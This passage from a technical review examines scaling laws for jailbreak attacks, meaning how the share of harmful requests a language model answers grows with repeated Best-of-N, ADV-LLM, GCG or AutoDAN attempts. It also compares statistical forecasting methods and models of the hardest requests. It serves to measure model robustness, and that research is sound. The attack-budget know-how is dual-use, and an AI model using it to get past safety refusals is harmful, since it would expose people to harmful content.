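Llama 3 8B is an exception. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on every request within the budget. This left no tail of very hard requests, and −log(ASR) fell faster than a power law, as the theory predicts. However, Hughes and colleagues described the curve for Llama 3 as flattening after people had rejected some of the judge's verdicts, so the two papers probably treated the answers in question differently. Whether the data match the theory here depends on which version is right.

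### The same curve for mathematics and programming

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) found the same kind of curve outside jailbreaking. Models attempted each mathematics or programming problem up to 10,000 times, and a problem counted as solved if any answer was correct. The share of problems solved, which the paper calls coverage, corresponds to ASR@N.

Repetition helped weak models a great deal. Pythia-160M, a very small open model, solved 0.27% of problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style mathematics questions, with one attempt, and 57% with 10,000. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 82.9% after 100 attempts to 98.4% after 10,000. On most tasks, coverage c followed

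c ≈ exp(ak^b)

where k is the number of attempts. This is the formula that Hughes and colleagues used, except that the minus signs are inside a and b. The fit was visibly poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal proofs, and there was no curve to fit for the Pythia models on competitive programming, where none of them solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their analysis on 128 of the MATH problems, using the Pythia models. This is a cleaner test than HarmBench because Brown and colleagues drew all 10,000 attempts independently and didn't stop at the first success. The distributions of p again had tails close to a power law. The exponent implied by the fitted distribution agreed closely with the exponent of the averaged curve, more closely than for jailbreaking. Some agreement was inevitable because both exponents come from the same counts, but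 the agreement still suggests that the fitted distributions were adequate.

The power law also appears when models solve equations, which doesn't involve refusing requests, so it can't be a peculiarity of safety training. A wide spread of difficulty across equations or requests is enough to produce it.

Scoring errors can also make an item look unbreakable in both settings. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved every grade-school problem in one test set except one, which it failed 10,000 times in a row because the reference answer was wrong. Someone looking only at the curve would see a problem with p = 0 and might blame the model.

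### Requests that are hard for most models

A tail of hard requests could be due to the requests themselves or to the particular model under attack. Hughes and colleagues conclude from the rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between most pairs of models that some requests are inherently harder to jailbreak.

A version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breaking had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the other models. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this defence protects in a qualitatively different way. So a request's difficulty depends partly on the defence, and changing the defence can change which requests end up in the tail.

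The correlations were weaker between the logarithms of the numbers of attempts than between the rankings. Chance explains part of this. Even if p is fixed, the 95th percentile of the number of attempts before the first success is almost 60 times the 5th. The underlying difficulties are therefore probably more alike across models than the measured numbers suggest. But every model was tested with the same attack and the same judge. A request may rank as hard for every model because scrambled letters make it difficult to read, or because the judge rarely accepts an answer to it. Neither would show that models are especially likely to refuse requests on that topic.

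Two models can have different exponents even if their values of p are perfectly correlated across requests. If every request's p on one model is a tenth of its p on the other, the curve shifts to the right by a factor of ten and keeps its slope at large budgets. If each p on the first model is instead the square of the p on the second, the ranking of requests is still the same, but the first model's exponent is half the second's.

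Brown and colleagues found that, within a family of models, the curves for different sizes were close to pure shifts of one another. On a logarithmic axis, the curves had similar shapes but different starting points, so a given rise in coverage required multiplying the number of attempts by about the same factor for each size. The match is only approximate. A pure shift would have left the exponents equal, but those that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for Pythia on MATH rose from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest.

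### What the exponent belongs to

Because b depends on the distribution of p, anything that changes that distribution can change b. For instance, switching the attack from plain repetition to altered copies steepened the line. The exponent therefore describes a combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and calling it the exponent "of GPT-4o" is shorthand at best.

The choice of requests can matter just as much. Suppose a tester expands the GPT-4o-mini test from 159 requests to 179, and this attack can never succeed on the 20 new ones. The success rate drops from 64% to 57% after a hundred attempts, and from 95% to 84% after ten thousand. Although the model is unchanged, the exponent of a line through those two points falls from 0.47 to about 0.26, almost the same as for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the original set.

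Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why test sets so often have a suitable tail. First, benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty. Second, researchers are more likely to notice and pursue a striking pattern such as a power law, so the published cases may be a biased selection. Neither conjecture is a reason to expect the same exponent from requests chosen for another purpose, such as the handful of chemical and biological questions that a developer worries about most.

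When a test set mixes different kinds of requests, a short test can also miss how the curve behaves at large N. Suppose survival falls as N^(−0.6) for nine-tenths of the requests and as N^(−0.3) for the rest. At first, the larger group largely determines the slope because it makes up most of the unbroken requests. Beyond about 1,500 attempts, the smaller group makes up most of them, and the slope moves towards −0.3. A tester who stopped at a few hundred attempts would have measured mainly the larger group, which matters least to an attacker with a large budget.

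## Predicting success at large budgets from small samples

A tester who has made 100 attempts on each request may want to know the success rate after 1,000. Any request that produced a jailbreak in the first 100 attempts already counts as a success, so the forecast depends on the rest. Researchers have proposed several estimators that treat those requests very differently.

### Plugging in the observed rates

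Let n be the number of attempts made on each request and H the number that succeeded. The simplest estimator treats the observed rate H/n as the true p, calculates 1 − (1 − H/n)^N for each request and averages the results.

A request that never broke in 100 attempts has an estimated per-attempt success rate of H/n = 0, so its predicted chance of breaking is zero at every budget. A request that broke once in 100 attempts gets p = 0.01, which implies a 99.996% chance of breaking within 1,000. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore nearly equal to the share of requests that broke in the first 100, so the method predicts almost no growth.

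The estimator's error can be large. A request with a true p of 0.001 has a 63% chance of breaking within 1,000 attempts. In about nine out of ten tests of 100 attempts, it never breaks and the estimator returns 0%. In the remaining tests the estimator returns practically 100%, so the average estimate is 9.5%.

### Why direct estimates stop at n attempts

The survival formula given earlier, C(n − H, N) / C(n, N), known as the combinatorial estimator, doesn't have this bias. If a request never broke in a test, the formula also puts its survival at 100%, but only for budgets up to n. Over many repeated tests, those in which the same request does break offset this overestimate exactly.

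No formula can give an unbiased estimate of survival for every p when the budget N is above n. An estimator assigns a number to each possible count of successes, and the probability of each count is a polynomial in p of degree n. The estimator's average is therefore a polynomial of degree at most n, while the true survival, (1 − p)^N, has degree N, so the two can't agree for every p. With one attempt per request, for example, the average of any estimator is a straight line in p, but the survival over two attempts, (1 − p)^2, is a curve.

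Even when N is below n, the estimate becomes less reliable as N rises. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), which uses a related estimator to train models, notes that that estimator's variance grows as N approaches n because there are fewer subsets of attempts to average over.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per task determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, however many tasks are tested. (Pass@k is the name for ASR@N in mathematics and programming, with k as the budget.) They construct two distributions of p that give identical results in any test with 64 attempts per task. Survival is 1/(N + 1), a power law at large budgets, under one distribution, but eventually falls exponentially under the other. Testing more tasks would make the measurements more precise, but only more attempts per task could tell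 the two distributions apart. Any single estimate of success at a budget above n therefore generally depends on an assumption about the distribution of p.

### Regression on the curve

Hughes and colleagues made that assumption by fitting a straight line to log(−log(ASR)) against log N. Requests that never succeeded affect the line only by lowering the average success rates. Extending the line beyond n attempts implies that these requests will start to succeed at whatever rate keeps the line straight.

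Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, raise four statistical objections to regression:

- All the points on the curve come from the same attempts, so a lucky sample lifts them together. Ordinary regression assumes independent errors.
- The points are not equally precise. For a request with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the standard deviation of the estimate is 1 percentage point at N = 1 and 48 points at N = 100.
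- Some data sets may not follow a power law.
- Where a power law does hold, it may hold only at large budgets, so a line through the early points can have the wrong slope.

The first two objections mean that the fit uses the data inefficiently and that the usual error bars are wrong, but they don't imply that the forecast will be too high or too low. The last two are more serious for a long extrapolation, because refining the regression would not fix them.

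Kazdan and colleagues also report that regression often predicted success rates above 100%, which they capped at 100% before measuring the error. This criticism doesn't apply to the method of Hughes and colleagues. The equation that Kazdan and colleagues print treats −log(ASR), rather than its logarithm, as a linear function of log N, so the success rate is a power of N and can grow without limit. In the original formula, ASR = exp(−aN^(−b)), a is always positive, so the success rate can't exceed 100%.

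The two forms give very different forecasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 41.2% after 100 attempts and 62.7% after 1,000. Fitted to those two points, the form that Kazdan and colleagues print gives 95% at 10,000 attempts and 145% at 100,000. The original form gives 78.2% at 10,000, where the measured rate was 78.0%, and 88% at 100,000. Since the original form can't produce rates above 100%, the regression that Kazdan and colleagues tested must have used a different form. Its poor results are therefore not good evidence against the forecasts of Hughes and colleagues.

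### Sorting requests into bins

Schaeffer and colleagues fit the distribution of p, the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds, instead of the curve. Because n attempts can't measure a p much below 1/n, they divide the range of p into bins and put every request that never succeeded in the lowest one, from 0 to 1/n. They then choose the parameters that make the observed number of requests in each bin most likely. A request that never succeeded thus gets a small but unspecified p, and the shape of the fitted distribution determines how small.

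On synthetic data with a known power law, this method's relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of regression's. Schaeffer and colleagues equate this with needing 100 to 10,000 times less computation. The agreement on real data described earlier was based on all the attempts, so it doesn't test how well the method works with few.

The method wrongly treats each observed rate as exact when it assigns a request to a bin. For a request with p = 0.01, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts all fail and the request lands in the lowest bin. Kazdan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found that the method put too much weight on very hard requests and consistently underestimated success at large budgets. In one synthetic test, they spread 256 attempts over 64 problems and forecast success at 1,000 attempts. The typical error was about 17 percentage points, compared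 with 0.4 for the method they prefer. However, they drew p uniformly between 0 and 1, which is a special case of the Beta distribution that their own method assumes.

### The beta-binomial likelihood

The preferred method also assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across requests, but it works with the counts directly. The probability of H successes in n attempts, averaged over all possible values of p, is

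C(n, H) × B(α + H, β + n − H) / B(α, β)

The likelihood is the product of this probability over all the requests, and the fitted α and β are the values that maximize it. Putting them into the exact survival formula for the Beta distribution gives a forecast for any N.

For a request that never broke, H is 0 and the expression becomes B(α, β + n) / B(α, β), which is the probability under the model that a request survives n attempts. The request therefore counts as one that survived n attempts, and the method doesn't need an estimate of its p.

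Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values that Feng and colleagues use in their simulations. At large budgets, survival is about

S(N) ≈ [Γ(4.4) / Γ(4)] N^(−0.4) ≈ 1.69 N^(−0.4)

This gives a surviving fraction of 0.27 after 100 attempts, 0.11 after 1,000 and 0.04 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides this fraction by about 2.5, so 40% of the requests that survive 100 attempts also survive 1,000. The average success probability per attempt, p, is 9.1% for all requests and 0.38% for those that survive 100 attempts. If every survivor had a p of 0.38%, only about 3% would survive another 900 attempts. The fitted distribution predicts 40% because many survivors have a p well below 0.38%.

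The left tail of the distribution is the least certain part. In simulations with 159 requests, Feng and colleagues found that 50 attempts per request gave nearly as good an estimate of α and β as 1,000. But they drew the simulated requests from a Beta distribution. If the real left tail has a different shape, the fit can converge just as quickly to a wrong result.

### Spending more attempts on hard requests

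Once several attempts on a request have succeeded, further attempts on it add little to a forecast for large budgets. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts, so requests with no successes always come first. The beta-binomial fit remains valid despite the unequal numbers of attempts, because the choice of the next request depends only on results already recorded.

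The supporting calculation uses a simplified estimator and assumes that the tester knows p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, for each request. For a forecast at N attempts, the ideal number of test attempts on a request is proportional to √[p(1 − p)^(2N−1)]. This is largest at p = 1/(2N), or 0.0005 when N is 1,000, and it is zero for an unbreakable request. A real tester can't distinguish an unbreakable request from a very hard one, so under the practical rule the tester keeps trying both.

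The allocation rule helped most in synthetic tests with a few hard problems among many easy ones, and helped little or not at all when most were hard. A well-defended model probably resembles the second case. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues had difficulty separating the benefit of the allocation from that of the beta-binomial fit.

They tested the combined method on the jailbreaking data of Hughes and colleagues and the mathematics and programming data of Brown and colleagues. They used an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem to forecast success at budgets from 10 to 1,000 attempts, and compared the forecasts with rates calculated from what they describe as 10,000 attempts per problem. Their method's forecasts were the closest across the models and data sets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

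The mathematics and programming results are stronger evidence than the jailbreaking results. Kazdan and colleagues label the jailbreaking data AdvBench, but Hughes and colleagues used HarmBench, a different collection of requests. More importantly, most of the jailbreaking runs stopped soon after the first success, whereas Brown and colleagues made all 10,000 attempts.

### Anchoring the forecast to a measured rate

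Feng and colleagues developed a version of the beta-binomial method for jailbreaking, which they call SABER. One variant puts the fitted α and β straight into the large-N formula. The variant they prefer uses only α and starts from the success rate already measured at n. If survival is proportional to N^(−α), going from n attempts to N multiplies it by (n/N)^α, so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α

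Anchoring the forecast this way removes β and makes the curve pass through the measured point, even where the Beta distribution fits imperfectly. A request that was never jailbroken now affects the forecast in two ways, because it lowers both ASR@n and the fitted α.

To test the formula, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests for every combination of three attacks, two target models and two judges. The attacks were Best-of-N jailbreaking, which randomly alters the text of a request; ADV-LLM, a model trained to write additions to a request; and Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model that rewrites requests. The targets were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. For each combination, they drew 100 of the attempts on each request, used them to forecast ASR@1,000, and compared the forecast with the rate calculated from all 10,000 attempts.

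The anchored formula had a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for plugging in the observed rates. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the same comparison, but the individual results average 1.66.) This baseline is weak because it predicts almost no growth beyond 100 attempts, so its error is little more than the average rise in the success rate between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Regression would have been a harder test. Feng and colleagues report that the anchored formula did better than a regression variant at other budgets.

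The average also includes several easy cases. For example, ADV-LLM broke every request to Llama under one judge, and both estimators predicted this exactly. The largest error was for altered text against GPT-4.1-mini, where the forecast was 82.5% and the measured rate 88.6%. The forecast share of unbroken requests was therefore 17.5%, about one and a half times the true 11.4%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which makes models look safer than they are.

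They also checked whether the Beta distribution fits the counts. By their tests, it fit in nine of the twelve combinations, failed in two and was marginal in one. They attribute the poor fits to borderline test results or to an unusual number of requests on which jailbreaks almost never or almost always succeeded. They derive an extension that allows for a share of unbreakable requests, but their main forecasts leave it out and so assume that the success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase.

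### Attacks that change places as the budget grows

The parameters Feng and colleagues fitted explain why altered text overtakes ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini, as noted earlier. Under the HarmBench judge, ADV-LLM had α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, while altered text had α = 0.37 and β = 2.14. The table gives the success rates these values imply.

| Budget N | ADV-LLM | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
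| 10 | 49% | 50% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

The measured success rate at 1,000 attempts was 75% for ADV-LLM and 93% for altered text. ADV-LLM succeeds quickly on many requests but almost never on a large group of others. Altered text is less effective on a typical request, but fewer requests are very hard for it.

The order of the attacks also depends on the target model. ADV-LLM was trained on attacks against Llama 3 8B, and against the closely related Llama 3.1 8B its fitted α was 1.44, compared with 0.81 for altered text. The fitted values imply a first-attempt success rate of 68% for ADV-LLM and 5% for altered text, so altered text never overtakes it.

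### The budget needed for a target success rate

A tester can also turn the question around and ask how many attempts an attacker needs to break a given share of requests, such as 95%. Solving the anchored formula for N gives

N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − target)]^(1/α)

Feng and colleagues suggest reporting the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate as a measure of robustness, because it is easy to interpret and reflects how the success rate grows. Their formula implies that a smaller α means slower growth and a larger budget, although they write the opposite. Suppose 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and the target is 95%. The share that has not succeeded must then fall from 20% to 5%. This takes about 570 attempts in total with α = 0.8, 3,200 with α = 0.4, and about 100,000 with α = 0.2.

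The number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate has 1/α in its exponent, so a small error in α can change the estimate greatly. ADV-LLM jailbroke GPT-4.1-mini on about 63% of requests within 100 attempts. With the fitted α of 0.16, reaching 95% would take about 25 million attempts, but with an α of 0.20 it would take about 2 million. The same change in α would shift a forecast of ASR@1,000 by only about 2 percentage points.

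The published test of the inverse formula does not include such cases. Feng and colleagues started from 200 attempts per request and predicted the budget for 95% success in three combinations. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true budgets were 484, 320 and 223. The longest extrapolation reached 2.4 times the initial number of attempts, and the last prediction was below the 200 attempts already made, so the results lend very little support to estimates in the millions.

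### How far the tests reach

The methods start from different amounts of data, but none of the main tests goes beyond 10,000 attempts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) extends the beta-binomial method to a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, which can fit a test set with separate groups of easy and hard tasks. The paper tests this method on mathematics and science questions, each with 80 recorded attempts.

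| Test | Attempts per request or task | Largest budget forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, regression | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Kazdan and colleagues, beta-binomial | about 1 to 100 on average | 1,000 |
| Feng and colleagues, anchored formula | 10 to 200 | 1,000 |
| Tironi and colleagues, Beta mixture | 5 or more | up to 80 |

Most of these forecasts extend the budget by one or two powers of ten. Kazdan and colleagues note that AI companies need forecasts that reach several powers of ten further than theirs. They add that companies can also make far more attempts, in which case power-law fitting might work better than it did in the paper's tests. Those tests used 10,000 attempts per problem, so they couldn't check any p below 0.0001.

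Singh and Singh measured how much the distributional assumption contributes to a forecast, using the 10,000-attempt records of Brown and colleagues. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, they imagined a test with 16 attempts per problem and no noise from a limited number of problems. The results of such a test would be compatible with anywhere from 0.09% to 17% of problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The full record gives about 6.7%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrows to between 6.6% and 6.8%.

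The beta-binomial forecast from 64 attempts was 8.7%, well outside that range, so the assumption made the answer worse. On a set of grade-school problems, the error was in the opposite direction and far larger. Llama-3-70B had one very hard problem among 126 easy ones, and about 0.2% of the set should have remained unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The beta-binomial forecast was 0.001%, because a smooth distribution fitted to the easy problems assigns almost no probability to an isolated hard one. If the problems had been harmful requests, the first forecast would have understated the attacker's success and the second would have overstated it.

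The findings of Feng and colleagues and those of Singh and Singh suggest different ways to divide a fixed number of attempts among requests. With 10,000 simulated attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. This split is a good choice if the Beta distribution is correct, but a tester who doubts that it is needs more attempts per request to check.

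### What the confidence intervals leave out

Feng and colleagues calculate a standard error for α and get the anchored formula's interval by putting the ends of α's 95% range into the formula. This method treats ASR@n as exact. If the 159 requests are a sample from a wider population, a measured ASR@100 of 77% has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. With α = 0.37, that error alone adds almost 3 points in each direction at 1,000 attempts.

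The calculation also assumes that errors in α follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and HarmBench supplies 159. For success over several attempts, the paper finds no obvious way to construct a conventional confidence interval and proposes a Bayesian model with separate levels for attempts and questions. Feng and colleagues found in their own simulations that the formula for the standard error became inaccurate with few requests.

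Tironi and colleagues account for the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited set of tasks. With 30 mathematics problems and five attempts on each, their 95% intervals for success within 60 attempts were 25 to 30 percentage points wide. A developer with 30 questions about chemical weapons should expect similar uncertainty, even for this modest extrapolation. Tironi and colleagues recommend the combinatorial estimator whenever there are enough attempts to use it.

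These intervals all assume that the Beta distribution, or mixture of them, is correct. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption matters. The two worst forecasts for altered text against GPT-4.1-mini were off by 3.2 and 6.1 points, more than three times the standard deviation between repeated draws of attempts. The forecasts and the measured rates used the same requests, so the choice of requests can't explain the errors either.

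A much safer interval makes no assumption about the distribution of p. Singh and Singh show that if survival after n attempts lies between a and b, survival after N attempts lies between a^(N/n) and b. The lower limit applies if every request has the same p, and the upper limit applies if every request either breaks on the first attempt or never breaks. If survival is exactly 23% after 100 attempts, it is between 0.00004% and 23% after 1,000. This interval is far too wide to be useful, so nearly all the apparent precision of a forecast comes from the assumed distribution.

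None of the intervals account for the choice of judge either. For altered text against Llama 3.1 8B, the two judges differ by almost ten points, about six times the mean error of the anchored formula. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds that when a run stops at the first answer the judge accepts, the judge can affect which answers the model produces. Rescoring those answers with a different judge can't recover the attempts that the run never made.

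## Whether the curve stays a power law

The curve stays a power law only if the distribution of per-attempt success rates across requests has a left tail of one particular shape, and testers can measure very little of that tail. Two papers from 2026 argue that the curve eventually bends downwards, though for different reasons. It could also flatten if the attack can never succeed on some requests.

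### A model with no very hard requests

Llama 3 8B, the exception to the power law in the Best-of-N experiments, may already show such a bend. Schaeffer and colleagues count all 159 requests as broken, which leaves no very hard ones and makes survival fall faster than a power law.

This exception depends on very few verdicts. Hughes and colleagues report a final success rate of 94% for the model, which they call Llama 3.1 8B in that passage, after people checked the flagged answers. At that rate, the attack failed on nine or ten requests, which is enough to make the curve flatten instead.

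### A floor under the success probability

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, treat this kind of collapse as a general possibility. Their attacker adds fixed text to a request and then samples many responses. They call this prompt injection, although the text is added to the request itself and not hidden in material that an agent reads. Survival falls as a power law when the added text is weak or absent, but strong text makes it fall exponentially once the number of attempts is large enough.

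They derive both cases from one assumption about the distribution of p. Let p_min be the lowest value that p can approach across requests, and suppose that the share of requests with p within a small distance x of p_min is roughly proportional to x^b. With c as the constant of proportionality, survival at large budgets is

S(N) ≈ c Γ(b + 1) N^(−b) e^(−μN)

where μ = −log(1 − p_min), which is almost equal to p_min when p_min is small. If p_min is zero, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, the last factor disappears, and the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues remains. If p_min is positive, even the safest request gives way at some minimum rate, and the last factor eventually dominates.

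On logarithmic axes, the slope of this curve at budget N is −(b + μN). With b = 0.3 and p_min = 0.001, the effective exponent is 0.4 at 100 attempts, 1.3 at 1,000 and about 10 at 10,000. The made-up power law from the first section left 20% of requests unbroken after 100 attempts, 10% after 1,000 and 5% after 10,000. Multiplying by the exponential factor changes these to 18%, 3.7% and 0.0002%. A tester who stopped at 100 attempts would probably not notice the difference.

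### The spin-glass model

Halder and colleagues also built a simplified model of text generation to show how a floor could arise. The model uses ideas from the physics of spin glasses, materials in which many small magnets pull on one another in random and conflicting directions. Such a system has many nearly stable arrangements, which fall into clusters, rather than a single best one.

In the model, an answer is a string of plus and minus signs, and the request sets the random interactions between the signs. Sampling draws one string at random, with more stable strings more likely. Halder and colleagues label some of the most probable clusters of strings unsafe, so a jailbreak is an answer from one of those clusters.

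The attacker's added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls arrangements towards the unsafe clusters. Under a weak field, some requests still produce almost no unsafe answers, so p_min stays at zero and survival still follows a power law. A strong field gives every request a minimum chance above zero of an unsafe answer, so survival falls exponentially. The abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* equates short added texts with weak fields and long ones with strong fields.

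The calculation shows that a solvable system can satisfy the assumption about p. It is much weaker evidence about real language models, because Halder and colleagues replaced language with two symbols and chose the random pulls for mathematical convenience. They call their model a prototype.

### Testing the two regimes

Halder and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models, with Mistral-7B as the judge. They compared plain requests with requests that included text from two automated attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN. According to the abstract, the models ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the main trends held for both attacks and for requests from AdvBench and HarmBench.

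Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed substantially from a straight line, while the curve for a model that Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed approximately straight. They conclude that the power law persists for stronger models, because the curve's shape depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training.

A simpler reading of the same comparison is that the added text shifts the whole curve to smaller budgets. If it multiplies every p by 100, a collapse that would have come at 100,000 attempts comes at 1,000. A more resistant model has lower values of p, which moves the collapse to larger budgets, possibly beyond the end of the test. So a straight line in the GPT-Turbo-4.5 test doesn't show that the curve stays straight at larger budgets. The plain and attacked curves could even have the same shape, with only one collapse inside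 the tested range.

### Barriers with a normal distribution

In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli argues that the curve isn't a power law even before any collapse. He measures a request's difficulty by its barrier, −ln p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A request with p = 10% has a barrier of 2.3, and one with p = 0.1% has a barrier of 6.9.

The term comes from a physical picture in which a harmful answer must cross a barrier, as a molecule must gain enough energy to react. Each request has a fixed barrier from safety training, and each altered copy adds a random amount to that barrier. The chance of a harmful response falls exponentially with the total height. Averaging that chance over the copies gives the request's p. Five parameters describe how the fixed and random parts vary across a test set. For ordinary Best-of-N attacks, they reduce to a good approximation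 to two, the mean and spread of the effective barrier.

If barriers follow a normal distribution, p follows a log-normal one, and very small values of p are rarer than a power law requires. With the mean of 4.40 and standard deviation of 1.76 that Biroli fitted for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about 45% of requests have p below 1%, 7.7% have p below 0.1%, and 0.3% have p below 0.01%. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.1% leaves about a sixth of the requests, and lowering it again to 0.01% leaves about a twenty-fifth of those. Under a power law, each tenfold reduction would leave the same fraction.

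As a result, the exponent rises as the budget grows. For very large N it is approximately

(log N − mean barrier) / (spread)²

It therefore grows with the logarithm of N, much more slowly than under Halder and colleagues' formula, where it grows in proportion to N. The curve doesn't become a straight line at any budget, but it doesn't suddenly collapse either.

Biroli fitted the model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using the first 400 AdvBench requests for two of them and 100 for the others. The last column gives p for a request with an average barrier.

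| Model | Requests | Mean barrier | Spread | Typical p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before safety training | 100 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 | 2.75 | 1.89 | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 3.03 | 0.69 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 400 | 3.07 | 0.55 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 400 | 4.40 | 1.76 | 1% |

When an attacker can make many attempts, the spread in difficulty across requests matters more than the mean. Llama and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model are about equally easy to break on a typical request. But for requests two standard deviations harder than the mean, p is about 0.15% on Llama and 1.5% on Qwen, so an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts on Llama. Biroli concludes that uneven difficulty protects a model against patient attackers, but also means that some requests break almost at once.

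The absolute values are a poor guide to real attackers. For most of the work, Biroli added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, which requires access to its weights, and tuned the noise until typical requests broke on 1 to 5% of attempts. When he repeated the analysis on one model by altering characters in the request, as in the original Best-of-N attack, the fitted values changed, but the barriers still looked normally distributed. A hundred requests are too few to check whether the distribution stays normal far into the tail, and the forecast depends on the tail.

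### From 100 altered copies to 10,000

The strongest support for the log-normal tail comes from a separate run of 10,000 altered copies per request on the two safety-trained Qwen models. Biroli fitted a power law, the Beta model of Feng and colleagues, and his own model to results from up to 100 copies, then compared their forecasts with the longer run. He measured errors in the base-10 logarithm of survival, so an error of 0.30 means the forecast was off by a factor of two.

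Log-normal forecasts of survival had an average error of 0.09 in log10 units on both the smaller and the larger model, which is a factor of about 1.2. Beta forecasts had average errors of 0.22 on the smaller model and 0.29 on the larger one, or factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. The worst power-law forecast in the tests had an error of 1.30, a factor of 20.

These results also held up when Biroli fitted his model to a random half of the 400 requests and forecast the other half. Under the stricter ways of judging responses, his model's errors were between 0.02 and 0.07, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta model. On 200 HarmBench requests, with the smaller language model and the more lenient judge, he fitted the models to 50 copies and forecast a run of 1,950. The errors were 0.11 for his model, 0.19 for the Beta and 0.78 for the power law.

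The test was easier than the limit of 100 suggests, because Biroli sampled 300 responses to each of the 100 copies. The fit therefore used 30,000 responses per request, three times as many as the run it forecast. A tester who sends each altered copy once would have far less information about the hard requests. On the smaller model, the log-normal and Beta forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. They diverged only after survival had fallen below 0.1%, which is less than half a request out of 400.

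The larger model gives more useful evidence because it resisted many requests for more attempts. No single request accounted for more than half of the remaining survival until N = 5,000, so the table shows how the exponent changed while it still depended on a group of requests. Granite Guardian is a more lenient judge than the HarmBench classifier.

| Budget N | Measured, Granite | Measured, HarmBench | Log-normal fit, HarmBench |
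|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The exponent would rise somewhat even under the formula of Hughes and colleagues, because a straight line in −log(ASR) is a curve in survival while success rates are low. Biroli calculates that their formula, fitted at up to 100 attempts, would raise the exponent to at most 0.28. Under a Beta distribution, the exponent also rises at first, roughly as αN/(β + N), but levels off once N is well above β. The measured exponents do not level off, and each roughly threefold increase in budget in the table adds between 0.11 and 0.16.

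The log-normal model isn't exactly right either. Its published fit agrees closely with the measurements under the HarmBench judge, but fitting the mean and spread to the Granite verdicts gives an exponent of about 1.2 at 3,000 attempts, compared with a measured 0.89. In that case the tail was thinner than a power law's but thicker than a log-normal's, and a long extrapolation from the log-normal fit would have overestimated the attacker's success.

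### When the hardest request takes over

Biroli attributes the exponential collapse to testing a finite list. A list of 400 requests has a hardest one, and once all the others have almost certainly broken, the average survival is that request's survival divided by 400. This falls exponentially, whatever distribution the requests came from.

His fitted values predict when this should happen. The hardest of 400 draws from a normal distribution typically lies about three standard deviations above the mean. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under the Granite judge, this gives a barrier of 4.7, or one success in about 110 attempts. The measured figure was 111 attempts, and beyond that the exponent rose from about 2 to about 100. Under the HarmBench judge, the same calculation gives about 20,000 attempts, more than the test included.

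He also computed the curve for random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the log-normal curve until its hardest request dominated, which happened at a larger budget in larger subsets. If a longer list keeps delaying the collapse, then the collapse results from the list's limited length and isn't evidence about harmful requests in general.

The formula of Halder and colleagues already covers a finite list with a single hardest request. In that case, b is 0 and c is 1 divided by the number of requests, which gives exactly the survival that Biroli describes. The algebra is the same in both accounts, but they differ over whether p_min would stay positive as more requests were added to the list.

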